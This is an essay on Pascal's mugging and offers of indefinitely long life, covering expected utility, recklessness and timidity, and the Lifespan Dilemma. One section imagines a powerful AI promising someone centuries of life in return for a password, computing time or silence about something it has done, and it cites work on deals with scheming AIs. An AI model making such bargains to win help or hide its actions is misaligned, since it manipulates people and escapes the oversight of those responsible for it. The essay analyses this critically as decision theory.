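# Offers of indefinite life as a form of Pascal's mugging

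## Pascal's mugging and the promise of a longer life

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something small and backs the request with an offer or threat whose stakes are enormous but finite. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stakes are so large that even a tiny chance of honesty seems to justify complying, at least for anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability. Most people feel sure that complying would be foolish, but philosophers disagree about what the mistake is, if there is one.

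In one well-known version of Pascal's mugging, the stranger promises extra days of happy life. A survival offer promises a vastly longer life in return for a payment or service now. It is a harder case than a promise of money, because a rich person soon runs out of uses for more money, but it is much less obvious that anyone runs out of uses for more life. A powerful AI could make the same kind of offer to get a person's help.

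### Expected value and expected utility

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Hájek and Jackson describe a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 if it lands heads and costs $1 if it lands tails. The expected value of the bet is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability: half of $10, less half of $1, which is $4.50. Declining is worth nothing, so someone who values every dollar equally should take the bet. The one-half in the sum is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The credence is easy to settle for a fair coin but not for a stranger's promise, though calculating the expected value of the promise still requires a number.

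Dollars can be a poor measure of what is at stake. Suppose the gambler needs the dollar for the last bus home, and missing the bus would be as bad as winning $12 would be good. The bet is then worth 5 minus 6, or −1, so the gambler should keep the dollar. These rescaled figures are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly outcomes count in choices under risk. The same calculation done with utilities instead of dollars gives the expected utility. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a person should pick the option with the highest expected utility.

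Utility need not rise in proportion to the size of a prize. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer made this point in 1728 about the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The game's expected monetary value is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Cramer explained this by saying that twenty million coins are worth no more to a person than ten million, since ten million already satisfy every reasonable desire. A utility function with such a ceiling is bounded. A utility function is unbounded if, for every level of utility, some possible outcome exceeds it, even though each outcome's utility may be finite.

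Cramer's reason for a ceiling concerns money and what it buys. The same encyclopedia entry describes a version of the game that pays in days in Heaven, and notes that it is not clear why such days must lose value as they accumulate. The mugger relies on added days keeping their value.

### From the wager to the mugging

The puzzle takes its name from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should bet on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* distinguishes several versions of the argument in his *Pensées*, one of which already has extra life as the prize. Pascal reasons that a player who can stake one life to win three at even odds would be imprudent not to play, since half of three lives is one and a half, which is more than one. He then replaces the three lives with an eternity of happiness. Any positive probability multiplied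 by infinity is infinity, so wagering for God beats every finite alternative, however unlikely God's existence is.

The infinite reward gives Pascal's wager its force but also causes most of its problems. Diderot objected that an imam could make the same argument for Islam. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has half the believer's chance of an infinite prize, but half of infinity is still infinity, so by Pascal's reckoning the coin-tosser does as well as the believer. The classical versions of expected utility theory rule out infinite utilities.

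A finite prize avoids the coin-tossing problem, because half the chance of winning it is worth half as much, and it stays within the classical theory. Hájek and Jackson point out that it can also achieve most of what Pascal wanted. The wager's actual audience is finite, so someone in it has the lowest positive credence in God, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that person. Pascal's mugging applies the same reasoning to a stranger's offer.

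The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. The post describes a threat rather than an offer of longer life. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each caret stands for an arrow in a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The number in the threat has four arrows and is larger still.

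Yudkowsky compared how fast such numbers grow with how fast belief should shrink. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A program that computes 3^^^^3 is short, and adding another arrow takes only a few more bits, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows enormously. The claim of magic powers needs a longer program and makes the story extremely improbable, but not improbable enough to offset the number of victims. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give roughly 3^^^^3.

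Yudkowsky also explained in the post why the many-gods reply is weaker here. If all the expected utilities are infinite, it is easy to declare them equal and let them cancel. Finite ones would have to cancel exactly, since any small difference between two tiny probabilities, once multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else. He worried about an AI built to reason this way, which would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he offered no solution.

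### Bostrom's dialogue

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat in the puzzle with a trade. The paper, by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is a three-page dialogue in which a mugger has forgotten to bring a weapon and has to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet.

The mugger first offers money. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, and the mugger promises to come back the next day with double that amount, then ten times. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 livres is worth 20. Pascal replies that his estimate was for a repayment of 100 livres. He thinks 20,000 much less likely, and doubts that the mugger even has that much. He keeps the wallet because his credence falls as the promised sum grows.

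So the mugger changes the currency. Pascal confirms that he maximizes expected utility, that his utility is unbounded and that he counts it in happy days, with 2,000 days exactly twice as good as 1,000. He adds that he does not believe in risk aversion, nor in giving less weight to days because they lie further in the future. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a quadrillion. Asked for the chance that the mugger has the powers and will also use them to deliver on any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion. (He evidently thinks that a genuine wizard would keep his word about one time in ten.)

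The rest is arithmetic. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 "Util". A quadrillion is 10¹⁵, so his credence is 10⁻¹⁶. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would leave him exactly even:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ − 1 = 0

The mugger, feeling generous, offers 1,000 quadrillion:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal gives up one happy day for an expected 100, a net gain of 99. The promised life would last about 2.7 quadrillion years, roughly 200,000 times the age of the universe, but it is finite, as is every other quantity in the calculation. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

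The mugger's argument depends on nearly everything Pascal has conceded, including his refusal to discount the future. If Pascal gave each year one per cent less weight than the year before, even an endless run of happy days would be worth only about a hundred years of them, or some 37,000 days, and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of that is worth next to nothing. Strong enough risk aversion would also protect him, because he would then want more than a favourable average before giving up a certain day for an almost certain loss. The argument also requires Pascal to admit that the mugger might be telling the truth. Many philosophers think he should, because they accept regularity, the principle that a person should give zero credence only to what is impossible.

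Pascal's least noticeable concession is to give a single figure, 1 in 10 quadrillion, before he knows what the mugger will promise. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the dialogue from this point. Their Pascal refuses to quote any odds until he has heard the offer. He protests that the mugger can always name a reward big enough to beat whatever odds he gives, as in a game of saying the higher number, where whoever goes second wins. Even their mugger grants that Pascal might properly lower his credence once he learns what the promise is. Bostrom's Pascal lowers his sharply when the promise rises from 100 livres to 20,000, but doesn't revise it when the same man promises 1,000 quadrillion days of life.

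The result does not depend on what the mugger says. Hájek and Jackson observe that a passer-by who has said nothing also has some minute chance of being a wizard who would reward Pascal with aeons of happiness for his wallet. If the calculation is sound, Pascal should offer his wallet to people in a crowd without waiting to be asked. Hájek and Jackson add that some of these people might have a minute chance of punishing him for the gift instead, which makes it hard to tell whether the expected value favours giving.

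### The test and the four defences

Without the alley and the wizardry, what remains is a test. Accept the offer if

p × u(N) > c

where N is the promised span of extra life, u(N) is the utility of living it, p is the credence that paying will bring it about, and c is the utility of whatever the person gives up. In Bostrom's dialogue the left side is 100 and the right side is 1. Strictly speaking, p is a difference: the chance of getting the extra life after paying, less the chance of getting it anyway. Hiller and Hasan's own solution works on this difference. They argue that for every mugger who would reward payment there are many unseen possibilities that would reward refusal just as richly, so that paying may not raise the chance at all.

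If u(N) grows in proportion to N, as it does for Pascal, then for any credence above zero the mugger can name a lifespan long enough to pass the test. A theory is reckless if, for any sure payoff, it prefers some long-shot chance of a large enough payoff. Pascal's theory is reckless in this sense. Many authors, including Hájek and Jackson, call such theories "fanatical". Some philosophers accept the implication, even though the label sounds like a refutation, because the alternatives also have unpleasant consequences. Any defence against the mugger has to answer Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's argument, in which a devil trades a dying person tickets for ever longer lives at slightly worse odds.

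The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes three parts of expected utility theory: a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. Someone who wants to refuse Pascal's mugger the wallet can change any of these parts or decline to do the calculation.

One defence is to lower p, the credence in a promise, as the promise grows. The leverage penalty, a form of this defence, cuts the credence in a claim in proportion to how much the claim says one's choice can affect. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* page describes a version in which the chance that anyone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. If Pascal applied a similar rule to days of life, a promise a hundred times longer would be a hundred times less credible. Pascal would then only break even on the mugger's final offer, as he did on the previous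 one, and the same would be true of any larger offer. However, a survival offer concerns only one person, so a penalty on numbers of people does not automatically cover it.

A person can also put a ceiling on u. Suppose that no life, however long, could count for more than a million happy days. Then the mugger can offer at most a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a million happy days, which is worth about nine millionths of a second of happiness, and promising a longer life cannot raise that value. But the ceiling is hard to justify, because Cramer's reason for capping the value of money does not obviously apply to time.

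The third defence, small-probability discounting, keeps Pascal's credence and his love of long life but changes how they combine. It treats chances below some threshold as zero or nearly zero. With a threshold of one in a trillion, Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ can be treated as zero, and zero times any number of happy days is zero. Hájek and Jackson cite Nicholas Smith as a defender of a similar principle, on which an agent can decide rationally without considering outcomes whose probability is small enough.

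Finally, a person can refuse to do the calculation. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own reluctance came from an instinct to resist "exploitation by arguments" that anyone could make. A commenter under his post argued that if a few unfounded assertions and a big number are enough to move someone, anyone can manipulate that person, and others will hear about it. Someone who turns down every unverifiable offer as a matter of policy need not dispute any particular value of p or u, but the policy has to be justified by how it fares across all the offers it covers, including any honest ones.

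### When the offer comes from an AI

The same test applies to a survival offer from an AI. The system asks someone for help now, perhaps a password, some computing time or silence about something it has done. In return it promises centuries of healthy life, or enormously more, once it has the means to provide them. Here c is whatever the helper gives up or risks, including, for a person with ordinary moral concerns, the harm that the help might do to others. As with Bostrom's wizard, p is the credence that the AI will be able to deliver multiplied by the credence that it will choose to if it can.

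As in Pascal's mugging, where the victim hands over his wallet tonight for magic promised tomorrow, the helper must act before receiving anything. The helper can look at what the AI is able to do today, but this gives little evidence about treatments that do not yet exist, and the helper cannot tell beforehand whether the AI means to keep the bargain. Nor can the helper withhold help until the treatment arrives. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks why any creature would honour an agreement after the other side has done its part and has nothing more to give. Human promise-keeping is usually explained by the fact that people deal with one another repeatedly and benefit from a reputation for honesty. This gives much less protection to someone who does a single favour for an AI that is about to become far more powerful.

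None of this makes p as small as 10⁻¹⁶, and the size of the promise required depends heavily on p. Someone who gives the AI a one-in-a-million chance of delivering, considers doing the favour as bad as losing a hundred happy days, and values days as Pascal does should accept any promise of more than 100 million days. That is about 270,000 years, which is far longer than any human life but far shorter than the life the mugger offers.

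No published work appears to analyse the case in which an AI promises one person a vastly longer life in exchange for help. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the related question of when to build AI far beyond human ability. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that, for people now alive, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His analysis does not involve anyone bargaining with an AI.

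Other researchers have studied the reverse bargain, in which humans promise to pay an AI later for its cooperation now. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that the AI cannot be sure humans will follow through, so humans have to offer more to make up for the risk. The mugger reasons the same way when he raises his offer to 1,000 quadrillion days. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that this strategy has a limit, because an AI that wanted half the universe's resources might not believe that humans would hand them over, much as Pascal did not believe in the 20,000 livres.

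## The case for taking the gamble

Bostrom's Pascal loses his wallet because he has agreed to maximize expected utility and to put no upper limit on the utility of happy days. The best case for accepting a survival offer starts from a series of trades that most people would be glad to make, rather than from expected utility theory, and it ends at odds like the mugger's. It may therefore also apply to people who have made neither of Pascal's commitments.

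### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed, with no afterlife to come. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%. After an hour the person has made 50,000 trades, and they die that night.

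| Trades made | Years promised | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 50% |
| 36,823 | 10^36,823 | about 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, and refusing one seems much too cautious, but together the trades exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death the same night. About three-quarters of the way through, the odds reach 1 in 10¹⁶, the same odds that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger. Anyone who considers every trade up to that point an improvement, and who ranks gambles consistently, prefers a gamble at those odds to a certain year of life.

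### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas turn the story into a proof about every theory for ranking gambles. They consider gambles that pay either a single prize, such as a span of extra life, or nothing. A theory is reckless if, for any sure payoff, it ranks a gamble higher as long as the finite prize is large enough, however small the probability of winning it. A theory is timid if, however strictly one defines "slight", there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for. A theory is non-transitive if it ranks some gamble A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

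Suppose that a theory is not timid. Then for some slight cut in probability, say 0.1% of its current value, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for the cut. The argument starts with 100 years of life for sure and a target probability, say one in a trillion. Each step cuts the probability by 0.1% and raises the payoff enough to make the new gamble better than the last. After 27,618 steps, the probability has reached the target. If the theory is transitive, the final gamble is better than the 100 years at the start. The same procedure works for any sure payoff and any target probability, so any transitive theory that is not timid is reckless.

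Beckstead and Thomas define timidity so that a small enough drop in probability counts as slight even if it crosses a supposed threshold. A finite number of cuts is therefore always enough. Without this condition, the cuts could keep shrinking, and the probability could approach a threshold without ever passing it.

The proof does not rely on multiplying probabilities by values, so giving up expected utility theory is not enough to escape it. A leading rival theory, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. It replaces the probability p of a prize with r(p), so a long shot is worth r(p) × u(N). That product still has no limit if u has none. If a cautious person's r squares every probability, the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ shrinks to 10⁻³², and he has to add sixteen zeros to his promise to compensate.

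Being undecided may not help either. Suppose someone thinks that extra years probably lose their value eventually, but gives a little credence to the view that they never do. Many philosophers would handle this kind of doubt with expected utility theory too. Beckstead and Thomas apply a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to this person. If the person always prefers an option that is better according to every theory they take seriously, their utility function has to be a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions. A single unbounded function makes the whole sum unbounded, so even a small credence in recklessness makes the person reckless. Some philosophers avoid this result by acting only on the theory they find most credible. Beckstead and Thomas present the result as a problem for the expected-utility treatment of moral doubt as much as a reason to be reckless.

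### The Lifespan Dilemma

Under the devil's exact terms, people who value later years less than earlier ones have a reason to stop trading eventually. Suppose someone's utility rises with the logarithm of lifespan, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Each increase is then smaller relative to the utility they already stand to lose. They should stop after about a thousand trades, with a 37% chance of living 10^1,000 years.

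This way out fails if the devil raises the payoff faster. *The Lifespan Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes such a set of offers. Yudkowsky took the underlying argument from the computer engineer Wei Dai, who had pointed out that anyone with unbounded utility over lifespan would give up an 80% chance of an enormously long life for a 1-in-3^^^3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. Dai considered this a reason to reject unbounded utility. Yudkowsky noticed that a salesman could lead someone to accept the same tiny chance through a series of small, attractive steps.

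The customer begins with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For one penny, an agent of a powerful being called Omega will raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years but multiply the chance of getting it by 0.999999, which brings it to 79.99992%. In every later trade, the new lifespan is 10 raised to the power of the old one, and the chance is again multiplied by 0.999999.

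Someone with logarithmic utility would still take these trades. The first trade raises the logarithm of their lifespan from 10 billion to a 1 followed by 10 billion zeros, in exchange for a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of survival. The later gains are even larger.

After about 2.3 billion trades, the customer has 1 chance in 10^1,000 of living for a number of years given by a tower of exponents about 2.3 billion tens high. Otherwise the customer dies within the hour. The salesman then offers to restore the original 80% gamble for another penny. A customer who accepts has paid two cents to end up where they began. Their non-transitive preferences lead to this loss, because they prefer each gamble to the one before it but also prefer the first to the last.

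A utility function that grows even more slowly than the logarithm only delays the problem. Someone who cared only about the height of the tower, which goes up by one with each trade, would stop after about a million trades. But the salesman can offer this customer another series, which begins with an 80% chance of a lifespan given by a tower of ten tens. For a penny and a ten-billionth off the chance, he will replace that tower with one whose height is the first tower's value. As long as utility has no ceiling, some series of offers grows fast enough to keep the customer trading.

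Yudkowsky thought that other notorious puzzles about large numbers had obvious answers, including Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which an enormous population with lives barely worth living seems better than a smaller and much happier one. The Lifespan Dilemma confused him, and the harder he pressed himself for an answer, the stranger his intuitions became. He found the final gamble very hard to accept. But anyone who refuses it has to refuse some particular trade leading to it, and every trade gains an unimaginable amount of life for a negligible risk.

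A commenter advised him to refuse at an arbitrary step, arguing that human motives do not add up to a consistent theory anyway. That would stop the salesman, but it would also mean turning down a vastly longer life to avoid a one-in-a-million cut in the odds, without explaining why the previous trade was fine.

### Wilkinson's arguments for recklessness

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that recklessness is the least bad option. His "fanaticism" is nearly the same condition, applied to moral value such as the number of lives saved. He first questions the intuition against fanaticism, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive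 rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. Reluctance to bet on a long shot could come from the same habit of rounding small chances down to zero.

Wilkinson uses a chain of trades like the devil's, but he concedes that many readers would rather reject one of the trades than accept the conclusion. He gives those readers a different argument, which also works with years of life. Suppose a woman prefers 100 years for sure to a one-in-a-trillion chance of a finite lifespan, however long. Would she also turn down the gamble if the safe option were only one hour?

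If she would take the gamble in that case, her preferences depend on scale. She switches to the safe option when both the hour and the prize are multiplied by 876,600, which turns the hour into a century, although the two choices have the same structure. If she would instead refuse the gamble for any sure amount, even a second, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no finite lifespan at the lower probability is better than a single second at the higher one. Otherwise a chain of improvements could take her from the sure second to a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than recklessness.

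The objection that a person's choices depend on scale is less damaging when the stakes are years of life than when they are moral value. Wilkinson accepts that a person's first dollar or apple can reasonably matter more than the hundredth, and someone might feel the same about centuries. The woman can then admit that her choices depend on scale, but she needs a reason to think that extra life loses value.

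His remaining arguments are about events that nobody's choice can affect. In a version by Beckstead and Thomas, the prize is the creation of happy lives. In the table, N is a trillion times n, and p is a trillion times q.

| | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project here | N lives | 0 | 0 |
| Small project here | 0 | n lives | 0 |
| Distant galaxy, whatever we do | n lives | 0 | 0 |
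| Large project plus galaxy | N + n lives | 0 | 0 |
| Small project plus galaxy | n lives | n lives | 0 |

The large project is clearly better than the small one because it offers a trillion times as many lives at a trillion times the probability. But if the distant galaxy is counted, the choice is between N + n lives with probability p and n lives with the very slightly higher probability p + q. Anyone with a timid theory must accept that, for some numbers like these, the larger prize is no better. The comparison between two local projects then depends on lives in a galaxy that neither can reach.

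Wilkinson's favourite argument uses the ancient Indus Valley instead of the galaxy. Archaeologists still know little about this civilization. Suppose we are extremely unsure how much happiness and suffering it contained, and want to compare a modest sure gain with a tiny chance of a huge one. To judge the world as a whole, we add the unknown value of the Indus Valley to both. The sure gain lifts the total past a given level only if the total would otherwise fall just short of it. If the uncertainty is wide enough in both directions, falling just short is so improbable that the gamble gives at least as good a chance of passing any given level, and a better chance of passing some.

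Most decision theorists accept stochastic dominance, the principle that an option with this advantage is better. So even a timid person has to choose the long shot while the Indus Valley remains a mystery. Yet the same person knows that if archaeologists solved the mystery, the long shot would no longer seem better, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers it deeply irrational to make a choice you already know you would reverse if you learned more.

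These arguments apply only partly to an offer of survival, because a person considering only their own lifespan has no reason to count what happened in the Indus Valley. Wilkinson limits his conclusion to moral choices. He discusses the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that people live only once and make too few decisions for long-odds bets to average out. Wilkinson grants that this looks like a good reason to reject reckless choices about one's own life, though not about the world. An answer in *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a discussion on the EA Forum, similarly argues that a ceiling on utility is at least a little plausible for an individual's own payoffs, but not at all plausible in ethics. The devil's tickets and the Lifespan Dilemma do not have this limitation, since both are about a single person's life.

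### Trouble from the St. Petersburg game

Recklessness has serious problems of its own, and the St. Petersburg game, with its doubling prizes, shows one of them. If the prizes are years of life and the player values every year equally, the game has infinite expected value, so the player prefers a chance to play it to any finite number of years. Whatever they win, they would rather give it back and play again. After winning 1,024 years, for example, they would do so even though a new game has only a 1-in-1,024 chance of paying more.

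Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has this problem, even those unrelated to expected utility. For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. Likewise, there is an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, an x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for sure, and so on. A single gamble can then offer all of these payoffs, with probability 1/2 of x₁, 1/4 of x₂, 1/8 of x₃, and so on without end.

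The combined gamble is at least as good as a bare 1/8 chance of x₃, because it never gives less and sometimes gives more. That chance is better than getting x₂ for sure, so the gamble is too. The same reasoning applies to each of the other prizes, so the gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. This conflicts with the very plausible principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both this gamble, the principle implies that the gamble is better than itself. A reckless person has to give up either this principle or the even more plausible one that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

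*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2021) uses similar games to challenge the arguments from unaffected events. The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell proves that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

His proof starts with a St. Petersburg game W that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Games X and Y have the same odds as W, but every prize is one life smaller: 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than either. By separability, W here plus W in a distant galaxy must then be better than X here plus Y in that galaxy. But X and Y can depend on the same coins as W. One extra coin toss decides which of them creates a single life, and the other creates one life fewer than twice as many as W. X and Y each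 keep their original odds, but together they always create twice as many lives as W, just as two copies of W do. Separability therefore implies that one pair of games is better than another pair that has the same result in every case, which is impossible.

The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness. Wilkinson relies on the idea that if an option would be no better than another whatever one learned, it is no better now. Russell points out that reckless people break this rule too. Suppose a reckless person can choose between two separate St. Petersburg-style games, one with slightly larger prizes. That game is better, but once its result is known, it is worth only some finite prize, and the reckless person prefers the other, unplayed game to any finite prize. So they too would take back their choice whatever they learned. Together with stochastic dominance, the rule that Wilkinson uses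 against timid people implies that recklessness is false.

Weaker versions of both principles are consistent with recklessness, and Russell shows that they can still support it with some extra assumptions. For instance, he limits separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. But he is not sure why anyone should believe the limited principle, since the natural reason for believing it supports the general one equally well. In a later reply, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson concedes that the argument from general separability is unsound, but maintains that a more careful argument from unaffected events is still compelling. Russell says he does not know whether fanaticism is true and finds every consistent position strange.

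Russell's results weaken the case against timidity but do not refute the trilemma. Someone who refuses the devil's trades has fewer awkward implications to explain, but still has to say which trade to turn down and why.

### Any chance of living forever

The drawback of recklessness most relevant to survival offers is that a reckless person prefers any chance of living forever, however small, to any finite life for sure. Beckstead and Thomas prove this. Suppose the sure option is 100 years and the chance of living forever is one in a trillion. By recklessness, there is some finite lifespan that the person would choose over the 100 years even at one in a trillion. Living forever is better than that lifespan, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever is at least as good as the same chance of that lifespan, and therefore better than the 100 years.

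The person only has to think that an endless happy life is better than any finite one. They do not have to put a number on eternity or accept expected utility theory. Anyone reckless enough to accept the mugger's offer of a large finite reward will therefore give up any finite life for a chance at an infinite one, so Pascal's original wager still arises even if the mugger promises only finite rewards.

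An offer of "indefinite" life could mean a finite life or an infinite one. If it means only an end to ageing, the promised life is finite. A person who never aged but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident every year would live about 10,000 years on average and would certainly die eventually. A person could have a chance of living forever only if the yearly risk kept falling, fast enough that all the future risks added up to a finite total. Someone offered "indefinite" life by an advanced AI may think this wildly unlikely, but will probably not give it a probability of exactly zero.

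For a reckless listener, that tiny credence outweighs every finite consideration. It doesn't matter whether the finite part of the promise is a thousand years or a quadrillion, and any finite sacrifice is worth making if it raises the chance of endless life. Bostrom's mugger had to calculate how many days to offer, but a mugger who offered a reckless Pascal "indefinite" life would not need to.

But recklessness does not always favour accepting. Refusing may also leave some chance of endless life, perhaps through medicine that someone else invents. With one further plausible assumption, Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person always prefers the higher chance of an infinite payoff, whatever finite goods come with the lower one. This removes the old difficulty that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God seems as good as believing in him. It also means that a reckless person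 should refuse an AI's offer if helping the AI would make endless life even slightly less likely, for example because the AI might kill its helpers. The decision would depend entirely on which of two tiny chances is greater, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

Beckstead and Thomas think that giving priority to infinite value might change everyday behaviour less than one would expect, because the things that improve a finite future often improve the chance of an infinite one too. It would still change people's reasons: the main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to provide infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer might be a minor consideration. In some cases, though, behaviour would change drastically. They imagine a future civilization that is nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and is right. It can use its resources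 to build a finite utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If its people were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they grew more certain that it was hopeless.

### Neither reckless nor opposed

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023, published in a journal in 2025) argues against requiring people to refuse long shots, but does not conclude that they must accept them. It therefore differs from both the view that a rational person must take a good enough long shot and the view that a rational person must sometimes refuse every long shot.

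He agrees that intuition favours refusing. Most people would choose 100 good years for sure over a gamble with a one-in-a-googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of something better, however good, and instant death otherwise. He quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1977 that the opposite preference is "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility".

Real decisions, however, are rarely between a certainty and a long shot. A voter's candidate usually has a fair chance already, and one vote changes that chance slightly. Similarly, a survival offer can slightly raise the chance of a very long life for someone who might have one anyway. Tarsney therefore considers a broader rule against long shots. Under this rule, there is some sure improvement and some probability so small that one should always take the improvement rather than shift that much probability from a worse outcome to a better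 one, however far apart the outcomes are.

He shows that a person who follows this rule can end up worse off through a series of trades that she regards as improvements. Suppose that the sure improvement is one extra year, the small probability is 1 in 1,000, and there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes. A woman who follows the rule starts with 1,001 extra years in every outcome. Someone offers to add a year in every outcome and take away 1,001 years in just one of them. Under her rule she accepts, since she gets a sure year for a 1-in-1,000 risk. The same person then makes the same offer for each of the other outcomes in turn. After 1,000 trades she has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001 in every outcome, which leaves her with 1,000 years for certain instead of 1,001.

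To avoid this result, someone who follows the rule would have to accept circular preferences, deny that a guaranteed better outcome beats a guaranteed worse one, or hold that some outcome is too good to improve. The result rests on weaker assumptions than Wilkinson needs for recklessness. Tarsney also tries to turn the proof into an argument for recklessness, but with much less success. He has to assume that a rational person can rank every pair of gambles, which he doubts, and even then he gets only a weak conclusion that someone with bounded utility could accept.

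He recommends a middle position to people who find recklessness counterintuitive. On this view, a rational person may have incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good. Such a person could rationally turn down the mugger. They could also refuse long shots for quite a while, as long as they treated each choice as binding on later ones. In the example of the extra years, the woman could make 999 of the trades but would have to refuse the last, because it would leave her with something worse than she started with.

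Tarsney does not try to answer the arguments for recklessness, and the only reason he gives for preferring the middle position is that recklessness is so hard to believe. The position also depends on incomplete preferences being rational. Tarsney has since written *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears, which is forthcoming in the *Philosophical Review*.

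## The case for believing a promise less as it grows

Unlike the devil at the deathbed and Omega's agent, who both state exact odds, a stranger in an alley leaves the listener to estimate them. The listener can therefore believe a promise less as it grows, enough that a bigger promise is no more tempting than a small one. This defence lets the listener keep using expected value and still count the full worth of a long life.

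*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the EA Forum, presents this defence as a loophole in Beckstead and Thomas's argument. Their proof still holds. Someone who knew for certain that a ticket for 10^36,823 years had 1 chance in 10¹⁶ of working would have to be reckless, timid or non-transitive. But nobody knows such odds for certain outside thought experiments, and the defence only has to cover promises that people might really hear.

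### Baumann's reply to Bostrom

Baumann's *Counting On Numbers* (2009) replied to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*. It begins with the higher-number game that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal complains about, in which few people would want to go first. In a second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The two games are the same, because m/n is greater than 1 exactly when m is greater than n. Bostrom's Pascal goes first in this game when he gives odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion and then lets the mugger choose the number of days.

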